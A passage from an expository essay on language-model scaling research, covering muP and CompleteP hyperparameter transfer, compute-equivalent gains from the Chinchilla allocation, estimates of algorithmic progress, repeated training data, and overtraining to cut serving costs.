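The method also helped with debugging. When a separate language model with 6 billion parameters kept breaking down midway through training, the researchers used the muP rules in reverse to work out which settings would cause the same failure in a model with 100 million parameters. The small model failed in the same way. They then found better settings for it by random search and solved the problem on the large one.

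### Depth

The theory behind muP covers width, but Yang and colleagues found by experiment that settings also carried over fairly well to deeper networks, larger batches and longer training. However, the best scale for the starting weights did not carry over to deeper networks, and depth transfer mostly failed in transformers that apply normalisation after each layer instead of before it. Settings that mainly limit overfitting, such as weight decay, transferred poorly. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and the right amount depends on how much training data there is as well as on the size of the model.

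Depth complicates transfer for much the same reason as width. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a step of training changes the total about twice as much in a network with twice as many layers. One remedy is to divide every layer's output by the number of layers, *L*. The other is to divide both the output and the learning rates inside the layers by √*L*. Yang and other colleagues had recommended the second, and argued that no rule of this kind would transfer settings perfectly.

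Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Don't be lazy*. They trained transformers with between 2 and 128 layers. The best learning rate and starting scale stayed stable across depths when they divided by *L*, a method they call CompleteP, but drifted under the √*L* rule, muP and the standard rules. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the √*L* rule makes layers "lazy". The weights inside each layer move so little that the layer's response to the change is almost linear, which wastes the non-linear part of the network.

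Most of the compute in the CompleteP study went into comparing models of different widths and depths. At 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than muP to reach the same loss with the best balance of width and depth, and 34.4% less with 179 layers. Few developers use the 179-layer shape, so the 11.8% saving is the better guide to what a typical team would gain.

The comparison also weakens a conclusion of the 2020 scaling paper. According to Dey and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues found that a width about 100 times the depth was best, and many developers have kept that ratio. (GPT-3's is 128.) But the 2020 team used the standard rules, whose settings suited shallower models and so put deeper ones at a disadvantage. With CompleteP, even a ratio of 10 came close to the lowest loss. Dey's coauthors include Joel Hestness, who led Baidu's scaling measurements in 2017 and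 now works at the chip company Cerebras.

Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple then disputed the finding about depth. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (2025), they found that settings transferred under both remedies, and that the √*L* rule gave a slightly lower loss for their largest model. They had added an extra normalisation step to the attention layers, but removing it did not reproduce the failure that Dey and colleagues had reported. They also found an error in CompleteP's rule for ε, the tiny constant in Adam's formula, and noticed that the released code did not follow the published rule. Dey and colleagues have since corrected both. Neither group trained anything much larger than two billion parameters, so it is still unclear which rule works better for the largest models.

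### Batch size, training length and weight decay

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also worked out rules for settings that muP doesn't cover, starting with batch size. When batches are small, the learning rate η should grow as the square root of the batch size. Most of each Adam step is then noise, which makes the parameters wander at random by an amount that grows with η² × (number of steps). If a team quadruples the batch size and trains on the same amount of text, it takes a quarter as many steps, so doubling η keeps the wandering the same. The total useful movement also stays the same. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise, and because Adam divides by the size of the noise, the useful part of each step doubles. Doubling η doubles it again, so a quarter as many steps cover the same distance. In the Apple group's experiments, the best base learning rate stayed in place under this rule and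 drifted without it.

Training for longer requires a lower learning rate. With the batch size fixed, the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, so a run 100 times longer needs a rate 10 times lower. Other researchers had measured exponents between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size, which is consistent with this. If a team processes the extra text in larger batches and takes the same number of steps, the increase for larger batches cancels the decrease for longer training. The Apple group found that the best rate then hardly moved. They warn that this should fail for very large batches and that they tested only one schedule for lowering the learning rate.

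If Apple's rule for longer runs holds for GPT-3, it casts some doubt on the 2022 test. The 2022 team chose a learning rate from runs of 4 billion and 16 billion tokens and used it for 300 billion, which the rule implies was about four times too high. They saw little difference between their 4-billion and 16-billion runs, where the rule predicts a factor of two in the best learning rate, though a random search may be too coarse to detect that. They suspected that the transferred settings were aggressive and gave this as a possible reason why the model kept diverging.

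The Apple group's rule for weight decay corrects a side effect of muP. Common software multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, so when muP lowers the hidden layers' learning rate in proportion to 1/*n*, their weight decay weakens too. Both CompleteP and the Apple rules compensate by multiplying the decay setting by the width ratio. The Apple group also increases the setting with the square root of the batch size, and found that it then transferred between batch sizes.

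With rules for every direction of scaling, Mlodozeniec and colleagues could search for settings that were far too numerous to tune on a large model. They gave each of 13 types of component its own learning rate, weight decay and starting scale, and adjusted some of these by depth as well. They searched on a model with 50 million parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens. At that size, a model that used the best single value of each setting for all components had to train 2.3 times as long to reach the same loss. Most of the advantage disappeared when they transferred the settings to a still modest model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 26 billion tokens, which takes about 420 times the compute. The paper gives the speed-up as 27% in one place and as 1.32 times, for about 600 times the compute, in another. The group could not tell whether the settings had transferred imperfectly or whether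 larger models gain less from such detailed tuning.

Li, Yoo and Yang (2025), in *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators*, derived a new transfer rule for networks that solve physics equations, such as those for fluid flow. These networks grow by handling finer detail instead of by getting wider, and the rule's scaling factor depends on a logarithm of the level of detail. On fluid flow, with a network of nearly a billion parameters, their method reached a lower error than ordinary tuning while using 30% of the compute.

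### Who uses it

The clearest early use of muP is the 2022 test, which the team ran in the GPT-3 codebase on GPT-3's training data. But it was a research run, and it doesn't show that OpenAI went on to train its products this way. The team also released a software package that automatically applies the rules to models written in PyTorch, the most widely used tool for building neural networks, so outside teams could adopt muP without understanding the theory.

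GPT-4 is the most important case for the spillover question, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used muP to train it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), extensive tuning of a model that large "is not feasible", so the company built "optimization methods that have very predictable behavior across multiple scales". These methods let it forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs. muP solves the same problem, and OpenAI staff had helped write the paper on it a year before. But the company's account of predictable scaling doesn't mention muP, and it declined to describe its training method, citing competition and safety. Its researchers may have used muP, a modified form of it, or rules of their own. A citation of the 2022 paper wouldn't show which, since OpenAI staff already knew about it.

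There is better evidence about companies that publish their training recipes. Cerebras tried muP on its open Cerebras-GPT models in 2023 and then developed CompleteP, whose code it shares with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. MiniCPM is a family of small open models, and its Chinese developers reported in 2024 that they had used the *Tensor Programs* rules for width and depth in their hyperparameter search. Apple's experiments show that its researchers have working transfer rules, but not whether its products depend on them.

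Meta has disclosed only part of its method. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced MetaP, a technique for setting each layer's learning rate and initialization scale, and said that the chosen values transferred across batch size, width, depth and number of training tokens. The Apple group later covered the same four dimensions. Meta didn't publish MetaP's rules. They are plausibly derived from muP, but this is only a guess.

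These records show that muP and related methods have spread among developers of open models, mostly for small models. The evidence for the largest models is indirect. Companies have strong reasons to use some method of this kind, and several have said they do, but those with the most compute no longer describe their training in enough detail for outsiders to identify the method.

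## 2023 to 2026: what these findings were worth in compute

Splitting a compute budget well and choosing a good learning rate both lower a model's loss, as does using more training compute. Researchers can therefore express the value of either method as an amount of extra compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) called this the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A gain of 5 means the old method would need five times as much training compute to match the new one.

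The measure was designed for techniques that developers add after training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. The researcher starts with two models trained with the same compute, *C*, one with the new technique and one without. The researcher measures how well each performs, then works out the compute, *C*′, that a model without the technique would need to match the one that has it. The gain is *C*′ / *C*. Every model in the comparison should have the best split between size and data for its compute budget, because otherwise the effect of a bad split gets mixed with the effect of the technique.

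Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they often gave only a lower bound on how much extra training compute an improvement was equivalent to. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. They estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model that had taken only 7 times as much. A gain on one test is therefore a poor guide to how much better a model is in general. Loss on ordinary text is a broader measure, and scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer both improve it.

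### A better split of GPT-3's budget

For a run that has already happened, the calculation is easier in reverse. The Chinchilla formula gives a loss for GPT-3's 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The gain is GPT-3's compute divided by the least compute needed to reach the same loss.

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, GPT-3's size penalty is 406.4 / *N*^0.34 = 0.061 and its data penalty is 410.7 / *D*^0.28 = 0.251, which puts the loss 0.312 above the floor. At the cheapest split, 0.34 times the size penalty equals 0.28 times the data penalty. The penalties must still add up to 0.312, so they have to be 0.141 and 0.171. Solving for the model size and the number of tokens gives

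*N* = (406.4 / 0.141)^(1/0.34) ≈ 15 billion,

*D* = (410.7 / 0.171)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.18 trillion.

Training this model takes 6*ND*, or 1.06 × 10²³ operations, about a third of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³. The gain is 3.0.

The answer changes a good deal with the constants:

| Constants | Cheapest model with GPT-3's loss | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15 billion | 1.18 trillion | 79 | 3.0 |
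| Published fit before rounding | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 52 | 2.4 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 19 | 1.6 |

The gain depends on how far GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter was below the best ratio. The published constants exaggerate the shortage of text, giving GPT-3 a data penalty of 0.25, while the refit gives 0.13. The rounding error accounts for the difference between 2.4 and 3.0, and the early stop in the fitting program accounts for the rest.

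The refit is the better guide, so the allocation finding was worth about 1.6 times GPT-3's compute. Even that number is uncertain, because the refit's constant for the data penalty is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and shows, using both existing and newly trained models, that such fits are sensitive to the choices behind them.

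Other published estimates are larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the gain at a factor of 1.75 for models of GPT-2's scale and 4 for models of the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations. Both papers compare the Chinchilla split between parameters and text with the split the 2020 formula recommends, not with what a particular developer did. The gain grows with compute because the 2020 formula adds parameters faster than text, which makes its recommended split steadily worse.

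Gundlach and colleagues also used the rounded constants. With the refitted constants, their figure of 3.7 falls to about 2.4. They acknowledge that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers followed.

All these figures use 2020 practice as the baseline. Kaplan and colleagues had expected their rule to take 65% less compute than the older habit of training a smaller model almost to convergence, a 2.9-fold efficiency gain. Applied to GPT-3, the older habit would have produced a model with about 65 billion parameters, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. Under the refitted formula, that run would have used only about 4% more compute than the minimum needed to reach the same loss.

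If this is right, the 2020 advice worsened the split of compute between model size and training data, and much of the 2022 gain came from reversing that advice. This is a long extrapolation, since nobody in 2020 had trained a model that size to near convergence or assembled that much text for one. But it suggests that the scaling team's contribution to capabilities was not mainly a better training recipe.

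### The value of well-chosen settings

The best evidence on hyperparameter transfer is the test on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 in *Tensor Programs V*. The loss was 1.98 with settings from a small model and 2.03 with OpenAI's 2020 settings. Converting that 0.05 difference into compute requires a curve relating loss to compute, and the result depends heavily on the minimum loss the curve assumes.

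Under the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, which has no floor on the loss, a drop from 2.03 to 1.98 takes 1.6 times as much compute. The published Chinchilla formula has a floor of 1.69, so the part of the loss that training can remove falls from 0.34 to 0.29. When compute is split optimally between model size and training data, that part shrinks as *C*^(−0.154), so the same drop takes (0.34 / 0.29)^(1/0.154), or 2.8, times as much compute. The refitted floor of 1.82 leaves less loss to remove, which raises the multiple to 4.5. Neither floor was measured on OpenAI's text.

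Comparing the models avoids this problem. The new model did about as well on the tests overall as OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model from 2020, which trained on the same number of tokens and so used 1.9 times as much compute. This is probably the most trustworthy figure, though it may overstate muP's benefit because the models differed in more than their settings.

The method also saves tuning runs, because the search cost 7% of the final run instead of about 11 times the final run. How much of that counts as a gain depends on what the developer would otherwise have done:

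- A developer who would have searched at full size saves almost all of the cost. The total falls from 12 times the final run to 1.07 times, a gain of about 11. But nobody had the budget to tune a large model that way.
- A developer who would have guessed, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, gets the better loss and pays an extra 7%, so the gain is about 1.8.
- A developer who already had good settings gains nothing and loses the cost of the search.

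The translation experiments in *Tensor Programs V* compared transferred hyperparameters with the default settings in fairseq, a widely used toolkit that the team presumed had already been heavily tuned. On the smaller task, the typical transferred result scored 35.33, just below the default's 35.40. On the larger task, the scores were 26.34 and 26.40. With a small tuning budget, transfer matched the work of experienced engineers but did not improve on it.

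No single number therefore describes what muP was worth to the field. A gain of 1.8x is plausible for a company that had been setting a large model's learning rate by rule of thumb, but the gain might be close to 1x for a company with its own reliable rules. The search takes a smaller share of the total compute as models grow, because the small model can stay the same size. The search for the 6.7-billion-parameter model would have used only 0.25% of the compute that went into the full GPT-3.

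### Compared with all algorithmic progress

Ho and colleagues tried to measure how fast training methods improve overall. They collected more than 200 results from language models between 2012 and 2023 on standard test texts, mostly Wikipedia articles. They fitted these results with a formula like Chinchilla's, in which a newer model's parameters and data count for more. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

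Other estimates from the period are similar. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of about 2.1 a year from experiments on individual changes. Amodei's 2025 guess, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, was about 4 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a higher figure of about 6, with wide uncertainty.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach each level of ability, using models from 2023 to 2025. That compute fell by a median factor of 16 a year across levels, and by a weighted average of 60. The post's author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

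At each of these rates, the two findings are worth the following amounts of ordinary progress:

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Allocation (gain of 1.6) | Transfer (gain of 1.9, before search costs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 8 months | 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 | 6 months | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 6 | 3 months | 4 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2 months | 3 months |
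| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1 month | 2 months |

The fairest comparison is with the two lowest rates, which cover the years when the findings appeared and count only the main phase of training. MIRI's figure also includes later phases, and it measures how quickly others catch up with a level of ability already reached. Those followers have help that the leader did not. For example, Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a small model on a larger model's explanations gives about a tenfold gain. Recent models may also be better adapted to the tests, and some get part of their performance from reasoning at length when they answer, which training compute doesn't capture.

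Adding the two columns together would be a mistake, because improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of changes whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold gave only a 7.9-fold gain when combined.

They also doubt that progress comes at a steady yearly rate. Most of the changes they tested helped by less than a factor of two at both small and large scale. But the benefit of moving from LSTMs to transformers grew with compute, and they estimated it at 352 times on a 2023 budget. They ranked the Chinchilla split as the second-largest source of progress, though the 3.7 figure behind that ranking is probably too high. The 352 figure is also a bold extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters.

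The total is just as uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten, and most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. If so, the scaling and transfer findings make up a larger share of the progress that came from new methods.

### Effects that the ratio leaves out

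A compute-equivalent gain is a one-time improvement. A company that switches to the better split gets the factor of 1.6 on every later run, but it can't make the same switch again the next year, and it loses its lead once competitors read the paper and switch too. Sustaining the yearly rates above requires a steady supply of new findings.

Some findings also speed up later research, an effect that the gain of 1.6 or 1.9 doesn't include. Researchers usually test ideas on small models, and *Tensor Programs V* points out that the settings they find there often work badly when they scale up, which can make a good idea look like a failure. Reliable hyperparameter transfer removes that source of error. A scaling curve shows whether an idea's advantage grows or shrinks with model size, which a single small run can't show.

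The measure also ignores risk. If a large run has a one-in-three chance of failing and having to start again, the team will need 1.5 runs on average, so a method that removes the danger is worth a factor of 1.5 even if it leaves the final loss unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues found in their own tests that some normalisation methods and learning-rate schedules saved little compute but made training noticeably more stable. For a company that can afford only one attempt, the average understates the benefit, because without the method it may end up with no completed run.

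The measure's biggest omission is probably spending. It holds compute fixed, but a forecast that makes a larger model look like a safe investment can increase the compute itself. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to scale. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found a power law and that "as a result" the field had been training larger and larger models. This is one sentence in an introduction, not a study of budgets, but Hoffmann and colleagues worked at a company that had trained such a model.

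Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, according to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite. A 1.6-fold gain equals about four months of that growth. So if the scaling laws led companies to spend on large models even four months sooner, they advanced capabilities as much as the corrected split of 2022 did.

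## 2022 to 2026: repeated data, longer training and the cost of use

The Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget if the developer has enough text. But developers run short of text, and they also have to pay to run the model after training. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers added both factors to the scaling formulas. Developers can now use the formulas to decide how many times to reuse a dataset and how far to overtrain a model (train it on more than about 20 tokens per parameter).

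Microsoft and Nvidia trained their 530-billion-parameter model on 270 billion tokens, but the Chinchilla formula called for 11 trillion, or more than 30 terabytes of text, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). Most languages have several orders of magnitude less text than that. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, and that good code, mathematics and medical text are especially scarce.

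### Repetition and the induction head

The obvious remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Each full pass through a dataset is called an epoch. In May 2022, Anthropic published the first systematic study of how repetition affects a large language model. Its lead author was Danny Hernandez, who had charted the growth of compute with Amodei at OpenAI. His co-authors included Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Chris Olah.

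Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens were unique text and 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. The researchers varied the size of the sample, which changed how often it was repeated. For example, a sample equal to 1% of the training tokens appeared 10 times, and one equal to 0.01% appeared 1,000 times.

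Repeating data a few times or thousands of times did little harm, but intermediate numbers of repeats did severe damage. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size.

Hernandez and colleagues explained this with rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated 10% of its training data perfectly, its loss there falls to zero. If memorising uses so much of its capacity that it predicts the other 90% only as well as the smaller model would, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Training lowers the average loss, so it favours memorising even though the model gets worse on new text. The model doesn't see a sample often enough to memorise it when there are few repeats,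 and a sample repeated thousands of times is so small that memorising it takes little capacity.

The team then looked for the damage inside the networks. They tested copying by giving each model the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row. With 3% repeated data, the models copied as badly as models a third of their size, although their general loss matched that of models only 15% smaller. The attention pattern that defines an induction head also degraded more than the general loss did. A two-layer model trained on unique text had a 92% probability of completing a second "Dursley" correctly, compared with 10% for the same model trained on repeated data.

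This result links a structure inside the network to the loss curve, and Hernandez and colleagues knew of only one other such link, the original induction-head result. But the evidence is mostly correlational. When they tried to trace the two-layer model's errors to a less active induction head or to interference from other heads, they found no clear evidence of either.

The half of the study that a training team could most easily use didn't depend on interpretability. The damage peaked at about the point where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero, so a team can watch that loss to tell when repetition is probably doing harm. The researchers offered this as a diagnostic for people who build training datasets, and wrote that interpretability could help anticipate safety problems in stronger models. Under the publication policy that Anthropic described a year later, the advice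 on data would probably count as capabilities research and the work on induction heads as alignment science. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the same spring that the study came out, but it has published too little about its training data for outsiders to tell whether the findings affected that model.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff's team, from Hugging Face, Harvard and the University of Turku, repeated the whole dataset instead of a small part of it. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number, the effective data:

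*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R* / *R*\*)).

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *R*\* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Passes through the data | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Share of the value of fresh text |
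|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 2 | 200 billion | 197 billion | 98% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 93% |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 66% |
| 64 | 6.4 trillion | 1.61 trillion | 25% |

However many times the model sees these 100 billion tokens, they can never be worth more than about 1.64 trillion fresh ones.

A second formula of the same shape discounts parameters beyond the number that the unique text can support. To test both formulas, the team trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens repeated four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained on 178 billion unique tokens. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (Cuervo and Marxer, 2024) lists constants for the text fit. With those constants, the formulas predict an increase of about 0.7%, most of it from the discount on parameters.

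This seems to conflict with the Anthropic result, but that experiment repeated a thousandth of the data 100 times, while this one repeated all of it four times. The two groups do disagree about very large models. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated from their measurements and predicted that as few as two repeats would cause significant damage in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, though less in longer runs. Muennighoff and colleagues found little harm from four epochs, but their models were less than a tenth of that size.

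Their results also changed the advice on how to spend compute. When text is scarce, extra compute should increase the number of epochs slightly faster than the number of parameters. On 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla split recommends reached a lower loss. They also found that replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower scores on language tasks. They expected that doubling a dataset with code and then training on it for four epochs would be about as good as having eight times as much unique data. Speech may behave differently. Cuervo and Marxer estimated *R*\* at 25 for models trained on recorded speech, and concluded that extra compute there should favour parameters over epochs.

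Muennighoff and colleagues openly sought to advance capabilities, hoping their findings would let developers scale further "to unlock new capabilities with current data". They also had in mind languages such as Basque and Slovenian, for which filtering one web collection leaves only about 100 million tokens. Some developers had already reused data without the formula. The Galactica models went through their data 4.25 times, and according to the formula the largest, with 120 billion parameters, should have been much smaller.

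Under the effective-data formula, more repetition can become useless but never harmful, yet the team's own model trained for 44 epochs got worse partway through. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a separate penalty for overfitting. Repeated tokens still reduce the shortage of data, but the penalty grows faster than linearly with the number of repeats and is steeper for larger models and smaller datasets. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about dataset size for linear regression, a far simpler kind of model. These results suggest that four passes is not a universal safe limit, because the limit depends on how large the model is relative to the unique text. The value of repetition was still under study in October 2026, when *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) appeared.

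### Adding the cost of use

To process one token for a user, a model with *N* parameters needs only the 2*N* operations of a prediction, not the full 6*N* of training. If it processes *T* tokens over its lifetime, the total compute is

6*ND* + 2*NT* = 2*N* × (3*D* + *T*).

Serving a model takes as much compute as training it once the number of tokens served, *T*, reaches three times the number of training tokens, *D*. A smaller model uses less compute per token served, but it needs more training text to reach the same loss.

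The table compares three models that should reach the same loss, according to the Chinchilla formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants. Compute is in units of 10²² operations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training only | With 2 trillion tokens served | With 20 trillion tokens served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 54.0 |
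| 7 billion | 575 billion | 82 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 30.4 |
| 4 billion | 2.1 trillion | 520 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 21.0 |

The 13-billion-parameter model takes the least compute to train. The 7-billion-parameter model takes about 19% more, but uses less compute overall once it has served about 330 billion tokens. At 20 trillion tokens, the smallest model uses the least compute overall, even though training it takes two and a half times as much as training the largest.

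Sardana, Portes and colleagues at MosaicML, a company that Databricks owns, worked out this trade-off in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), first presented in 2023. They also compared models with 13 billion and 7 billion parameters at 2 trillion tokens served, and estimated that the smaller one saves 17%. The table gives 28%. The paper's figure is lower mainly because it uses DeepMind's original fit, which requires much more training text and so makes training a larger share of the total cost. To match the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters when serving 10 trillion tokens, they recommended 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text, which saves 28%.

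Counting only operations understates the advantage of small models. Training usually runs chips at 40% to 60% of their rated speed, but generating text one token at a time can run them at as little as 1%. Sardana and colleagues calculated that serving 2 trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model takes only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative but costs 36% more. Their calculation requires a developer to forecast demand before training starts. They also assume that demand doesn't depend on model size, but a smaller model answers faster, so it may attract more use.

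### Meta's models

Meta acted on the idea before anyone had published this formula. In February 2023, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, argued that the Chinchilla rule ignores the cost of serving, and that a smaller model trained for longer is ultimately cheaper. They found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as the rule prescribes. Their papers and later accounts of the Llama models show how far the company went:

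| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 |
| LLaMA 13B (2023) | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 |
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 1.8 trillion | 257 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 210 |
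| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single GPU. It took about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute by the 6*ND* formula. Better data and changes to the network also contributed, so the allocation of compute between model size and training data doesn't fully explain the result. Meta also repeated its best text, using Wikipedia 2.45 times and books 2.23 times in the longer runs, while most of the web text appeared about once.

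Meta said it aimed to get the best performance at each serving budget and to make models accessible to more researchers. Overtraining served the second aim too, because people outside large companies can run small models. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *TinyLlama*, cited Meta's reasoning when they trained and released their own small open model.

Meta used scaling laws to choose both the size of its largest Llama 3 model and the mixture of text in its training data. Its own fits suggested that 405 billion parameters was about the best size for the compute available, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It deliberately trained the smaller models for much longer than was compute-optimal, then used the largest model to improve them during fine-tuning. For each candidate mixture of text, it trained several small models and extrapolated from their results to predict how a large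 model would perform.

The published formulas account for only part of the progress in these models. Scaling-law fits guided Meta's decisions, but the idea of training a small model for longer required only an estimate of what the model would cost to serve. It is much harder to establish whether the formula of Sardana and colleagues changed a released model.

### Do the laws hold for very long training?

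DeepMind had fitted its formula mostly to runs with no more than about 100 tokens per parameter, so its predictions for models like Llama 3 8B were extrapolations. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested them with 104 models. They rewrote the formula in terms of compute *C* and tokens per parameter *M*, assuming that the exponents for size and data are equal:

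*L* = *E* + (*a* × *M*^η + *b* × *M*^(−η)) × *C*^(−η).

Raising *M* increases the first term in the brackets (the penalty for a small model) and shrinks the second (the penalty for limited data). Because the exponent on compute, η, does not depend on *M*, overtraining should shift the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope, and their measurements showed nearly parallel lines. A given amount of overtraining therefore multiplies the compute needed to reach a given loss by the same factor at every scale. If the exponents for size and data are both 0.35, as in Muennighoff's fit, training at 32 times the best ratio takes about 2.7 times the compute to reach a given loss, and the resulting model is about 3.4 times smaller.

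Researchers from several universities and companies, including Toyota's research institute, wanted to reduce the risk of expensive training runs. They fitted a scaling formula to five small models and used it to accurately predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as training the five small ones combined.

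Sardana and colleagues went further, training 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling even at the highest ratio, which only their 150-million-parameter model reached. But it fell more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary ratios predict, so the 4-billion-parameter row in the table above is probably too optimistic. Gadre and colleagues may have avoided this error because one of their five models had 320 tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* supports this explanation by showing that the repeated-data formula also predicts less accurately when fitted only to runs near the best ratio.

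Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the rule, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion, so it takes about as many operations per token as an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model. A developer can therefore add parameters without increasing the operations per token. But for Trinity Large, 20 tokens per parameter means 260 billion training tokens if the developer counts only active parameters and 8 trillion if the developer counts them all. Sardana and colleagues cite 2024 work by Krajewski and colleagues on how the scaling of these models differs from that of ordinary ones. Meta considered a mixture-of-experts design for Llama 3 but rejected it to keep training as stable as possible.

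### Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune

A model with lower loss after the main phase of training doesn't always perform better after fine-tuning, when developers train it further on a smaller set of examples to make it follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in training. Before fine-tuning, more training always helped. After it, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several standard tests. Overall it was no better than a version trained on 1.5 trillion.

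The saved versions had also stopped at different learning rates, which could have caused the drop. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. Both the noise and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate did more damage to models that had trained longer. Past a certain point, this fragility outweighed the benefit of further training. Gentler fine-tuning delayed that point but also taught the model less.

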